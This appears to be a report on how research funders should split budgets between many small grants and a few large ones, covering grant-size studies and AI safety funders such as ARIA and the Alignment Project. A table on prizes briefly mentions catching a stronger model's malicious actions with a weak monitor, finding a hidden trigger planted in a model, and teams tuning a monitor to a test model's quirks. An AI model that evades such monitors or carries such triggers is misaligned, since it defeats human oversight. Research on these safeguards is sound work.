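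Carnehl and colleagues cite work by Azrieli, which finds that when some researchers hold back, each remaining applicant has a better chance, and this tempts some people to apply after all. The rule can still reduce the number of applications and leave researchers better off overall, especially when applying takes little effort compared with the value of a grant.

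## What does the evidence say about many small grants against a few large ones?

Most studies find that research output rises less than proportionally with grant size. That favours a larger number of moderate grants, as long as each is big enough to work with. But few of these studies separate the effect of the money from the ability of the people who won it. The most direct estimate of the best division, which covers US professors, suggests that funding is about as concentrated as it should be, but that much of it goes to the wrong people.

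### How much researchers differ in ability

The best way to divide the budget depends heavily on whether the most able team is twice or thirty times as able as the others. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, estimate this spread in ability by asking researchers how much pay they would give up for research funding.

A survey of professors at about 150 large US research institutions received 4,003 usable responses. One question asked professors to imagine that their university offered them $1 million of research funding if they took a lower salary for five years, and to name the lowest salary they would accept. Another offered $250,000, and two more covered trade-offs between salary and administrative work. The median professor would pay 10 cents for each extra dollar of research funding, so the $1 million would be worth a pay cut of $20,000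 a year for five years.

If two professors are alike in every other way and one would give up far more pay, she presumably expects to achieve more with the money. But professors also differ in how much they earn, how much funding they already have and how much their research depends on money. Bertolotti and colleagues therefore fit a model in which a researcher's output is

*Y* = *α* × *B*^*γ* × *R*^(1 − *γ*),

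where *B* is the research budget, *R* is the time spent on research, *γ* measures how much the work depends on money, and *α* is ability. Doubling both money and time doubles the output. Doubling the money alone raises it by 32% if *γ* is 0.4.

Within broad fields such as the natural sciences, a researcher at the 90th percentile of estimated ability is about 52 times as able as one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, and after adjusting for other differences between researchers, the ratio is about 29. For manufacturing firms, it is usually between 1.5 and 5. Citations in the same sample of researchers are about as unequal as estimated ability, with a 90–10 ratio of 56 after adjusting for field.

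"Ability" here means how much a researcher achieves with a given amount of money and time. It may come from talent, a well-equipped laboratory or a reputation that attracts good students. Bertolotti and colleagues can't separate these causes. The difference matters to a funder because talent moves with the researcher, while a good laboratory may result from earlier grants.

### Would the best division be more concentrated?

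Given these large differences in ability, Bertolotti and colleagues calculate how to divide money among researchers to maximize total output, keeping total funding for each of five broad fields fixed. In their model, a planner can change each researcher's guaranteed funding and administrative and teaching duties. Researchers then decide how long to work and how much time to spend raising more money.

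Under the planner's allocation, total output rises by about 160%, but funding doesn't become more concentrated. The inequality of guaranteed funding hardly changes, and the standard deviation of total research budgets falls by 18%. About a quarter of the money moves from one researcher to another. Duties become more unequal because the planner shifts them onto less productive researchers, but this adds little to output. In a similar calculation that maximizes researchers' own welfare, moving only the funding raises output by about 150%, compared with about 1% for moving only the duties.

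The earlier two-team example shows how output can rise so much without greater concentration. Suppose one team is 29 times as able as the other, output equals ability times the square root of the money, and the funder has given 80 units to the weaker team and 20 to the abler one. Swapping the two grants raises total output by 90%, though the money is as concentrated as before. Giving the abler team nearly everything would add only another 10%, because its returns have already diminished. So when ability varies this much, giving the larger grant to the abler team matters far more than getting the grant's exact size right.

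US professors' research funding is also very unequal. The guaranteed part averages about $52,000 a year, but the median is only $5,000. On average, researchers who should have a dollar more under the model's best division do have about a dollar more. But the typical gap between a researcher's actual and best budget is about $70,000 a year, roughly half the average budget.

Bertolotti and colleagues also calculate that raising output by the same 160% without changing how the money is divided would take about 41% more total research funding, or $14 billion a year across all the researchers the survey represents. Output can grow by a larger percentage than funding, even though each researcher has diminishing returns, for two reasons. In this calculation, everyone's guaranteed funding roughly triples, so researchers spend less time raising money and about 25% more time on research. The largest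 budget increases also tend to go to people whose work depends most on money. If researchers did not change how they use their time, funding would have to rise by 85%.

### Why the gain is an upper bound

The 160% figure is probably too high, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat it as a plausible upper bound. No professor in the survey gave up any pay. The answers also reflect researchers' beliefs about their own ability, which may be wrong.

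Overconfidence would do the most harm. Suppose two researchers are equally able, but one believes she is twice as able as the other. A funder that trusted her belief would give her 80 of 100 units and the other 20. It would expect about 5% more output than from an even split but get about 5% less.

Some checks support the survey's results. Professors who rate themselves as more productive do publish more, even among those with similar recent grant funding. The survey also asked what they would pay for fast home internet, which should be unrelated to scientific ability. Their answers were only slightly related to what they would pay for research money, so few of them seem to be careless about money in general. However, only about 3% of the invited professors completed the survey, though their publication and grant records were similar to those of the professors who didn't.

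A funder can't easily use the method to choose grantees, either. If a large grant depended on the answer, applicants would have a reason to exaggerate. Requiring them to actually give up pay would discourage this, but it has the same weakness as the matching grants discussed earlier, because a researcher with a wealthy spouse can give up more pay than one who supports a family.

Rank, age, type of research and other observable features explain very little of the gap between actual and best budgets, so the funder can't find the misplaced money by reading CVs either. Women's budgets are about $10,000 a year below the model's optimum, compared with those of men in similar positions. Researchers with more publications, citations or past grants have slightly more than the optimum. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* nevertheless cites evidence that past performance predicts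 future performance well. The survey estimates suggest that funders are right to favour people with strong records, but favour them slightly too much.

### Returns to larger grants

The more traditional approach compares what researchers produce with the grants they hold. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, did this for 374 Canadian researchers funded by the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, which has historically given modest grants to most applicants. They assume that impact is proportional to funding raised to the power *b*. If *b* is 1, researchers with twice the funding have twice the impact. If *b* is 0.5, they have only 41% more.

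| Discipline | Number of papers | Total citations | Citations of best paper | Number of highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal biology | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Chemistry | 0.84 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Ecology and evolution | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Eleven of the twelve estimates of *b* are below 1, so impact per dollar is generally lower for larger grants. But five of them, including all three for total citations, are too imprecise to rule out a true value of 1. Funding explains at most 28% of the variation in impact between researchers.

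Fortin and Currie then compare one researcher who has twice the average grant with two researchers who have average grants. On average, the better-funded researcher's best paper gets 58% more citations than the best paper of either of the others. But funding two people gives the funder two chances of a hit, and results vary so much that the better-funded researcher's best paper gets 14% fewer citations on average than the better of the other two researchers' best papers. The two smaller grants together also produce 20% more highly cited papers. This matches the earlier result that spreading the money can help even a funder that wants only one outstanding success, if luck matters enough.

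These comparisons don't control for ability, and researchers with large grants are probably more able on average. That would normally be a serious flaw, but it matters less here. In the two-team example with abilities of 2 and 1, the best division was 80/20, and the teams produced 17.9 and 4.5. The more able team had four times the money and produced four times as much, so *b* would be 1 even though each team's own returns diminish steeply. With the square-root formula, the last unit of money a team receives always adds half as much as its average unit, whatever the team's ability. A team that produces less per unit therefore also gains less from additional money. So if large grants produce less per dollar than small ones, the funder has made them too large, even if the people who hold them are more able.

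Fortin and Currie also follow the same researchers over time, which removes any difference in ability that stays constant. On average, researchers whose grants grew between 2002–2005 and 2006–2009 didn't publish more as a result. The best predictor of a researcher's impact in the second period was their impact in the first. Some papers may have come out too late to count. The grants were also small by US standards, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when a laboratory goes from $1 million a year to $2 million. Still, it fits poorly with the survey-based estimate that 41% more funding could produce 160% more output.

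### Papers that would have appeared anyway

Output per yen is a useful guide only if the grant is responsible for the output. Suppose every researcher would publish six papers without a grant, and each million yen adds one more. A researcher with 2 million yen publishes eight papers, or four per million. One with 20 million publishes 26, or 1.3 per million. The small grant looks three times as productive, though each million yen adds one paper in both cases.

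This problem affects the largest study of small and large grants, *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023). They examined 182,810 Japanese government grants in the life sciences and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013. To measure new ideas, they used the subject headings that librarians attach to medical papers, and called a heading "emerging" if it was among the 5% growing fastest in a given year. They counted the emerging headings on each grant-holder's papers in the three years before the grant and the six years after it began.

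Researchers with larger grants produced more emerging topics, but not proportionally more. Total output rose in line with total spending for grants of up to 5 million yen, while larger grants produced less per yen. The results were similar for topics that later became much more common. The funding schemes that did best were mostly small, and didn't restrict their awards to researchers with excellent records.

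Ohniwa and colleagues don't control for ability, and their measure of efficiency counts everything the grant-holder published afterwards, whether or not the grant paid for it. It also leaves out papers by co-investigators, who are more common on large grants. Both choices favour small grants. In the comparison before and after the grant, holders of one of the most prestigious grants produced the most successful new topics before the funding started. The grant may have been wasted on them, or the panel may have chosen them just after a few unusually good years, in which case their output would probably have fallen anyway.

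Fortin and Currie also counted all of a researcher's papers, so the same objection applies to their study. But it doesn't affect their finding that larger grants did not raise the same person's output, because papers that would have appeared anyway are counted in both of the periods being compared.

### What 19 studies of grant size found

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on the subject, of which 24 measured the link between funding and performance. Nineteen of these looked at grant size. In 17 of them, larger grants had a negative effect, no clear effect, or returns that levelled off or diminished above some size. The other two found that more money was associated with better results, but didn't check whether the benefit tailed off.

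That count is less decisive than it seems. Diminishing returns don't by themselves mean that a grant is too large, as the 80/20 example showed. Ten of the 24 studies reported only simple correlations, without adjusting for differences between researchers. Half of the 24 came from North America, where most of the work concerns biomedical research.

Some studies in the review do compare similar researchers or grants. In South Africa, Fedderke and Goldschmidt matched holders of generously funded research chairs with equally distinguished researchers who had no chair. The chair-holders produced somewhat more, but each additional paper cost 22 times as much. At the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, Danthi and colleagues compared 458 ordinary grants (median $1.87 million) with 165 grants funded by the 2009 economic stimulus (median $1.03 million). After adjusting for other differences,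 they found about the same citation impact per million dollars, so over that range two smaller grants were about as good as one larger one.

The funding level at which returns diminish varies. Berg found that US laboratories funded by the National Institute of General Medical Sciences produced only a little more as their funding rose above about $300,000 a year, and less once it passed about $750,000. At the National Institute of Mental Health, Doyle and colleagues found diminishing returns above about $4.5 million over the whole life of a grant. Berg's figures are annual, so the difference between the two findings is smaller than it looks.

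Nearly all of these studies measure success by papers, citations or journal prestige. Aagaard and colleagues think this understates the benefits of dispersing funds, because such measures may undervalue novel work. The measures could also understate the benefits of large grants, since a large project may spend years building a database or an instrument that leads to few papers by its own team but many by other researchers.

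### Is there a minimum useful grant?

When set-up costs are high, as in the earlier examples, a funder can also spread its money too thinly. The evidence for a minimum useful grant size is weaker than the evidence for diminishing returns above it.

Fortin and Currie saw signs that impact didn't rise with funding until a grant reached about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, but their sample had too few researchers to be sure. In *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016) summarise studies of research groups, in which productivity tends to rise until a group has about five to eight members. Beyond that, there is no conclusive evidence that larger groups do better, and at some point they may do worse.

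Paying even a small group of six people could easily use up several modest grants. A funder that has to pay for an entire new group therefore needs to give much larger grants than one that supplements a group's other funding. Most of the Canadian and Japanese researchers had university posts, so their small grants probably came on top of salaries and laboratories that others paid for. The success of small grants in those countries is a poor guide to what would happen if the same sums had to cover everything.

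Some facilities can't be divided because they are useless unless completed, so funders must decide whether to build them. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives the examples of large telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers, which many scientists share.

### What winning a grant adds

The best way to measure what a grant achieves is to compare applicants who narrowly won one with those who narrowly missed out. Panel scores are too imprecise to reliably rank applicants near the cut-off, so the two groups should be about equally able.

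In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Winning a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%.

Many of the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere, so Jacob and Lefgren mostly compared researchers who had NIH funding with researchers who had other funding. Their result therefore doesn't mean that $1.7 million buys only one paper's worth of research. But a funder that counts all its grantees' publications as its own achievement can overstate what its grants added. A grant adds most when the team has no other source of money. The study also covers only applicants near the cut-off, and an outstanding applicant might have gained more from a grant, or might have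 found other money even more easily.

### Long, flexible funding for chosen people

A funder that concentrates its money has to decide what to demand in return. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biomedical scientists supported by two US funders, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the NIH. The Institute chooses people instead of projects, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. NIH grants are for specific projects, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance of failure.

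The Howard Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to move into new subjects. They also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. The results fit Manso's theory, described earlier, of how to encourage risky work.

The institute selects some of the best scientists in the country, so their ability could also explain the difference. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers, gave more weight to those whose earlier records were most similar, and looked at how each group's output changed over time. These steps account for differences visible in the records, but the institute's selectors may have noticed promise that the records didn't show.

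This comparison is better evidence for patient funding than for large grants. The institute's scientists got more money and prestige as well as more freedom, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, or whether twice as many scientists with half the money and the same freedom would have done even better.

### Small grants first, large ones later

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied a US Department of Energy programme that gives small companies a first grant of about $150,000 to test an idea. Winners can then apply for a second grant of about $1 million. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, so Howell could compare companies just above the cut-off with those just below it.

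The first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%, and also increased its patents and revenue. The second grant had little effect, though it was nearly seven times as large. Some of the best companies didn't apply for it because they had already found private investors. On these figures, a funder that wants to help companies get started should move money from second grants to first ones.

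The first grants look like the trial grants discussed earlier, but they helped mainly because companies used the money to build and test prototypes. Companies short of cash benefited most. The grants don't seem to have helped by revealing which companies were able, since Howell found little sign that investors treated the award itself as a mark of quality. A small early grant can thus be worthwhile even if the funder learns nothing from it.

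University laboratories usually can't raise venture capital after a successful trial, so a large second grant may be their only way to continue. The weak results for second grants may therefore not apply to them.

### Paying for several years at once

A funder can also end up supporting fewer teams without giving any of them more to spend each year. The NIH has traditionally paid for a five-year grant in five annual instalments, each from that year's budget. In 2025, on instructions from the White House, it began paying for a larger share of its new grants in full at the start. Each of these grants takes several years' money out of a single year's budget, leaving less for other applicants.

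An agency with a steady budget of $500 million a year that gives five-year grants of $500,000 a year shows how large the effect can be. If it pays annually, $400 million goes to grants from earlier years, and the remaining $100 million starts 200 new ones. If it switches completely to paying up front, each new grant costs $2.5 million immediately.

| Year after the switch | Owed on earlier grants ($ million) | New grants, paid up front | New grants, paid annually |
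|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 80 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 120 | 200 |
| 4 | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| 5 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The number of new grants falls by 80% in the first year, then recovers as old commitments run out. It is back to normal by the fifth year, but the agency has made 600 awards over the five years instead of 1,000. If the agency used only half of its new money for up-front payments in the first year, it would make 120 awards that year, a drop of 40%.

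The evidence above gives little support for this kind of concentration. The winning teams have the same annual budgets as before, so the change doesn't give them larger laboratories or better equipment, and the funder supports fewer teams during the change. Success rates also fall, which reduces the amount of research left after subtracting the effort all applicants spend on proposals. The winners are more secure because a later budget cut can't take away money they already have, but this also means the agency can no longer withhold the next instalment from a team that has stopped working.

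## How do funders of AI safety research divide their budgets, and what do the models say about it?

Funders of AI safety research mostly split their money among dozens of teams. A British agency planned to make a single award of £18 million instead, but cancelled it before choosing a winner. In the models, splitting is also mostly the better choice for this field, because results are hard to judge and few teams have a track record. But the models suggest that each grant should be large enough to keep able people from leaving for AI companies.

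AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment (getting systems to do what people intend) and control (preventing harm even from a system that tries to cause it).

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60.

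About 13% of applicants therefore reached the shortlist, and 59% of those won a grant. The overall success rate was about 7.5%, somewhat lower than for the European Research Council's Advanced Grants. The timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed one week for the first stage, where most of the selection happened. If the Institute kept to that timetable, reviewers had to assess about 160 applications per working day.

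Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to write a full application with help from a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the Institute. If a first application takes three working days and a full one takes twenty, the 800 applicants would spend about 74 days per grant awarded, compared with 267 if everybody wrote a full application. The real saving is probably smaller, as it was with the US National Science Foundation's preliminary proposals, because applicants may work harder on the short form when it decides whether they are shortlisted.

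The sponsor's help can improve a project, but it also makes the final proposal a weaker sign of the team's own ability. The sponsor could learn a lot about a team in four weeks, much as a programme officer does during a trial grant. The final assessment panel, however, is independent of the sponsors. That protects applicants from a sponsor's favouritism, but the panel may never hear what the sponsor learned.

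Official pages are inconsistent about how much money the 60 projects received. In February 2026, the UK government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that £27 million was available and promised a second round that summer. But according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the funders awarded more than £27 million in the first round alone, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant would then be about £450,000, or about £250,000 if the first round used only the £15 million announced at the launch.

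The second round hasn't happened. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer as the expected date for new applications. By August, the institute said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Perhaps the first round used up the money.

The AI Security Institute normally pays teams monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. Unlike the instalments discussed earlier, payment in arrears gives a team a reason to finish the last part of the work, if the Institute can tell real progress from a good report. Teams must also cover a month's costs themselves before they are paid, although the Institute may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

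The AI Security Institute also has a Challenge Fund for smaller projects, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The Institute asks for research that wouldn't happen without the money (*Grants*). The condition is sensible, but applicants have an obvious reason to claim they meet it.

### A budget that grows with the applications

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large US philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, but had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. It was open to grants of many sizes, including quick payments for access to AI models.

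Coefficient Giving's total commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

The fixed-budget models fit this funder less well because a team has to meet the funder's standard instead of beating the other applicants. A strong rival therefore doesn't necessarily lower a team's chances or its incentive to work. The funder is more like Scherer's dart player, who could buy more darts as long as they were worth their cost.

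Staff time for evaluating applications may also be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving would need to make about 1,700 grants to commit $1 billion if its grants averaged £450,000 (roughly $600,000), as the Alignment Project's do. Each evaluation takes staff time whatever the size of the grant, so evaluation acts like a set-up cost and favours fewer, larger grants.

According to its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving closed its call for AI governance work in January 2026 and moved staff time towards finding important gaps itself. This saves applicants from writing proposals that fail. But a funder that looks for teams itself is more likely to miss one it has never heard of, as Florence's cathedral office might have missed Brunelleschi if it had not held an open competition.

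### Letting evaluators disagree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Most of the money goes to work on AI, though some goes to work on other risks, such as pandemics. The fund's method, the S-process, lets several evaluators direct money without first agreeing on a ranking.

Evaluators, called "recommenders", each estimate how much good another dollar would do at each organisation and how quickly that value falls as the organisation receives more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* calls these estimates marginal utility functions. Tallinn enters similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender. Software then simulates how the money would be divided, and everyone can revise their numbers after discussion. The funder makes the final decision, according to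 *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

Each recommender follows something like the rule of equal marginal returns, using personal estimates in place of known abilities. The result differs from an ordinary panel's when recommenders disagree. Suppose three recommenders each direct $100,000. One thinks project X produces 9 units of value per dollar, and the other two think it produces 1. All three think project Y produces 5. A panel that averaged their estimates would give X 3.7 and Y 5, so it would put all $300,000 into Y, assuming Y could use it. When each recommender directs their own share, X gets $100,000 from the one who favors it.

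In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process produced 88 recommendations totalling $34.3 million. The median was about $240,000, and the ten largest made up 38% of the money. Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, with six people in the Main Track and three each in the tracks on freedom and fairness. The fund also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's estimates.

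The two approaches led to very different grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated average. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated average. Twenty-eight of the 88 recommendations included no money from the Main Track, though its recommenders may have seen value in those projects and preferred to spend their share elsewhere.

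The amount recommended also depended heavily on the choice of evaluators. The Freedom Track recommended $4.7 million per person and the Fairness Track $0.6 million. The process hedges against one panel's mistakes, but the funder still has to decide whose judgment to trust.

In 2025, 28% of the recommended money was in matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if other donors also contribute. As with the matching grants discussed earlier, willingness to pay serves as a sign of quality. Because outside donors pay rather than the team, a young team can qualify without money of its own. But the pledges may favour teams that are good at raising money over those that are good at research.

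Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund normally need a small early payment, called a Speculation Grant, to be sure of consideration in its main round. The fund pays most of these grants within a month of approving them, while a full round takes six to eight months. In 2025, it had already paid about $6.7 million this way to organisations on its final list, or 19% of the total it expected them to receive. Teams can use these grants for their normal work, so the money does more than help the fund find out which teams are good. If it paid only for trials, 19% would be a large share to spend when the main money is split among many teams.

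For 2026, the fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, and expected to announce its main recommendations in September.

### The £18 million award that ARIA cancelled

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government agency that funds ambitious research, chose to concentrate its money. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to use mathematical proofs to check that AI systems are safe. For the programme's machine-learning work, ARIA planned to support several groups for about four months while they wrote detailed proposals, then give one of them £18 million. ARIA (2025) invited both existing organisations and new founding teams to apply, and wanted the whole research agenda housed in one place.

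In the models, high set-up costs can justify this plan. ARIA wanted an organisation with strong governance and security, which would be expensive to build five times, and splitting £18 million could leave each team with too little for research. But the first phase was only partly a trial, because it paid teams to write plans, and a team that writes an excellent plan may still be poor at the research.

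ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* records that the first phase funded up to five teams for three and a half months. The agency then cancelled the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities the award was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no team would pass the final selection.

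ARIA had paid several teams for plans it no longer needed, but it kept the £18 million. Changing course would have been much harder if it had given the whole sum to one team at the start. A funder that pays in stages may learn which team is best, and may also learn that the research itself is no longer worth doing. The earlier trial-grant examples leave out this second benefit.

The programme has since moved towards practical uses. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first areas. In the current cybersecurity call, ARIA asks teams to write security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it. These trials should reveal much more about a team's ability than a written plan, because other people can check the proofs and attack the software.

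Other funders fall between ARIA's original plan and the Alignment Project. In its 2026 call, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences offered two sizes of grant, each for one to three years: up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million (*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*). Two tiers let a funder support a project with high set-up costs without making every grant large.

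### Could prizes replace some of the grants?

With a prize, the funder would not have to guess which team is able. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, argues that prizes suit problems where the winner is hard to predict but a solution is easy to check. In AI safety, the winner is often hard to predict, but so is whether a proposed solution works. The table summarises his view of the main areas.

| Area | Possible target | Suitability for a prize |
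|---|---|---|
| Verifying how computing power is used | A device that limits a data centre to running finished AI models, at a set cost and quality | Most promising |
| Control | A weak model that catches a stronger model's malicious actions, with a set reliability and computing budget | Intermediate |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Finding a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model | Good for some problems |
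| Alignment | A panel's agreement that the problem, or part of it, is solved | Hard to specify in technical terms |
| Policy | No clear target | Probably poor |

The interpretability example comes from a $50,000 competition run by Jane Street, a trading firm, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The organisers knew what they had hidden, so they could easily recognise a correct answer. But a method that finds a deliberately hidden trigger may miss a dangerous tendency that arose unintentionally.

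Delaney warns that teams will exploit a badly written target. In the control example, a team might tune its supervisor to the quirks of the test model. The organisers could keep some test models secret, but those models would still have to resemble the real danger.

A panel of experts can judge a vaguer goal, but teams may then try to impress the panel instead of solving the problem. This risk matters more for very large prizes. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", awarded only if a very high standard is met. At $1 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling the panel is worth $1 million, enough to finance a serious attempt. He also doubts that one large final prize is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps.

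Prizes also discourage teams from sharing tools and failed attempts, so several teams may do the same work. Delaney suggests intermediate prizes for teams that publish partial results or promising failures. Halac and colleagues' best contest does the opposite, hiding failures to keep teams working. In safety research, secrecy would delay the benefits of any finding that another team or an AI company could use at once.

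Some donors may prefer prizes because they expect high investment returns and would rather pay later. If a donor's money doubles in a year, a $2 million prize paid next year costs only $1 million today. But a commenter on Delaney's essay points out that if the team could earn the same return, the prize is also worth only $1 million today to the team. The donor gains only if it expects a higher return than the team does. Delaney also suggests that better AI systems could later help with the judging, which would save experts' time now.

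Another comment proposes judging success in hindsight. For each year from 2027 to 2036, each of ten successive juries would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in that year. The first jury would decide one year afterwards and the last ten years afterwards. The 100 prizes would cost $1 billion. Later juries would know much more about which work had mattered, but a team might wait a decade for its money, so the scheme would do little for a new team that needs to pay salaries now.

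Combining grants with prizes may work better, as in Rietzke's models. Delaney recommends it because some teams are too poor or too cautious to work for a prize alone.

### How well the models fit AI safety

The table shows how six features of the field affect the choice between splitting the budget and concentrating it. The last column separates the sources' own arguments from inferences based on the earlier models.

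| Feature of the field | Effect on the choice | Who makes the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Results are hard to verify | Split | Delaney describes the difficulty; the effect is an inference |
| Few teams have a record | Split, but only among teams that could plausibly succeed | Inference |
| AI companies attract able people | Make each grant large enough, then split | Inference |
| Teams share methods | Split among methods, not just teams | OpenAI calls for different approaches; the rest is an inference |
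| Several funders are active | Support what the others neglect | Inference |
| There is little time for trials | Split at once if possible | ARIA describes the time pressure; the effect is an inference |

### Results and records

A trial helps a funder concentrate its money only if the funder can recognise a success. In the earlier example of a foundation that must give its main grant to one of two teams, a weak team always failed its trial. Suppose instead that reviewers can't reliably tell a real result from a plausible one, so a weak team appears to succeed half as often as an able one. The best trial grant then falls from 21 units to about 10, and the trial raises the chance of success from 40% to 43% rather than to 49%.

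A funder that can't learn much from trials should split its money if it can. In the same example, an even split without any trial gives a 57% chance of success. The argument for splitting is weaker for work such as ARIA's security software, where a trial is more informative and the funder can later concentrate its money with more confidence.

A funder could use an applicant's past record instead of a trial, but many applicants have no record in this field. The AI Security Institute counts experience and past results among its criteria, though it also wants people from other fields. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* welcomes applicants who are just beginning to explore the subject. A good record in mathematics or economics may be weak evidence that someone will do useful work on AI.

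That uncertainty is a reason to give newcomers some money, though less than established teams. Under the square-root formula from the first section, a newcomer with half the expected ability of an established team should get a quarter as much money. Funding newcomers also helps the funder learn which teams are good, but that knowledge is useful only if there is another round, so it is more useful to Coefficient Giving, which makes grants every year, than to a programme that runs once.

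Splitting a budget stops being useful when the next team on the list has almost no chance of succeeding. ARIA thought that probably no team would be good enough for its £18 million, and giving five unsuitable teams £3.6 million each wouldn't have helped.

### Competition from AI companies

Able researchers may have much better-paid offers from AI companies, so a funder that offers everyone a modest grant may attract only the less able. The same can happen in the used-car market, where buyers who can't judge quality offer a price that owners of good cars won't accept.

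Suppose a funder has 100 units and two teams, each with a 50% chance of being able to succeed, as in the vaccine example. An able team will turn down a grant of less than 60 units because its members can take company jobs instead. If the funder offers each team 50, only teams that can't succeed accept, and the chance of success is zero. If it offers all 100 to one team, the chance is 43%. Like a set-up cost, job offers from companies therefore favour concentrating the budget on one team.

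But people can also leave after the funder has paid. Suppose both teams are known to be capable and would accept any grant, but each has a 20% chance of losing its key people before it achieves anything. Giving one team the whole budget yields a 69% chance of at least one success, while splitting it between both yields 76%. Without the risk of departures, the two approaches would do equally well.

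These effects suggest that funders should set a minimum grant and use any remaining money to fund more teams. The minimum depends on who applies. A professor with a secure salary may do useful work with £50,000, but an independent team can't match company salaries with that amount. Researchers don't only consider pay, though, and the AI Security Institute has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

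### Teams that share methods

A funder can make many grants and still depend on only a few methods. Suppose it supports 60 projects, and each method has an independent 10% chance of being workable. If the projects use only six methods in total, the chance that at least one works is 47%. If they use 20, it is 88%.

Research fashions make a funder more likely to lose much of its portfolio at once, because most teams may adopt a popular tool that later disappoints. Delaney cites the declining interest in sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding meaningful patterns inside AI models, as a sign of how quickly interpretability changes direction.

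The Alignment Project funded work in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One project applies the economics of incentives to controlling AI systems, and another studies how to make training more predictable. In the UK government's announcement, Mia Glaese of OpenAI argues for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". But teams in different disciplines can share an assumption, such as that future AI systems will resemble today's. If that assumption is wrong, their projects may all fail.

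### Several funders at once

A funder that ignores what others give can accidentally concentrate the whole field's money. For the first section's two teams, the best division of 100 units was 80/20. If another funder has already given the abler team 100, the best division of the combined 200 is 160/40, so the second funder should give the abler team 60 and the weaker one 40. If others have already given the abler team 200, the second funder should give most of its money, 60 units, to the weaker team.

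How funders divide their budgets matters more as funding grows. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The new Transformative AI Fund plans to make fast, early grants and accept many failures, expecting a few large successes to make up for them. Its announcement, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, calls for many more funders and evaluators in that part of the field.

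When there are more funders, an unusual team has more chances to find one that believes in it. But extra funders help less if they all rely on the same advisers, and each separate application takes time from research. The Alignment Project reduces the time teams spend applying by letting several funders assess the same application, and each funder can use its own criteria.

### Little time for trial grants

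A trial that improves the choice of team may still not be worth the delay. The foundation's trial raised its chance of success from 40% to 49%, which is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the value of the result by less than about 18%. If that value halves every year, the trial can last at most about three and a half months, which is how long ARIA's first phase lasted. If it halves every three years, the trial can last ten months.

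The limit is much tighter when the funder can split its money immediately. In that case, trials raised the chance of success only from 57% to 58%. If the value of a result halves every year, a two-week delay cancels that gain.

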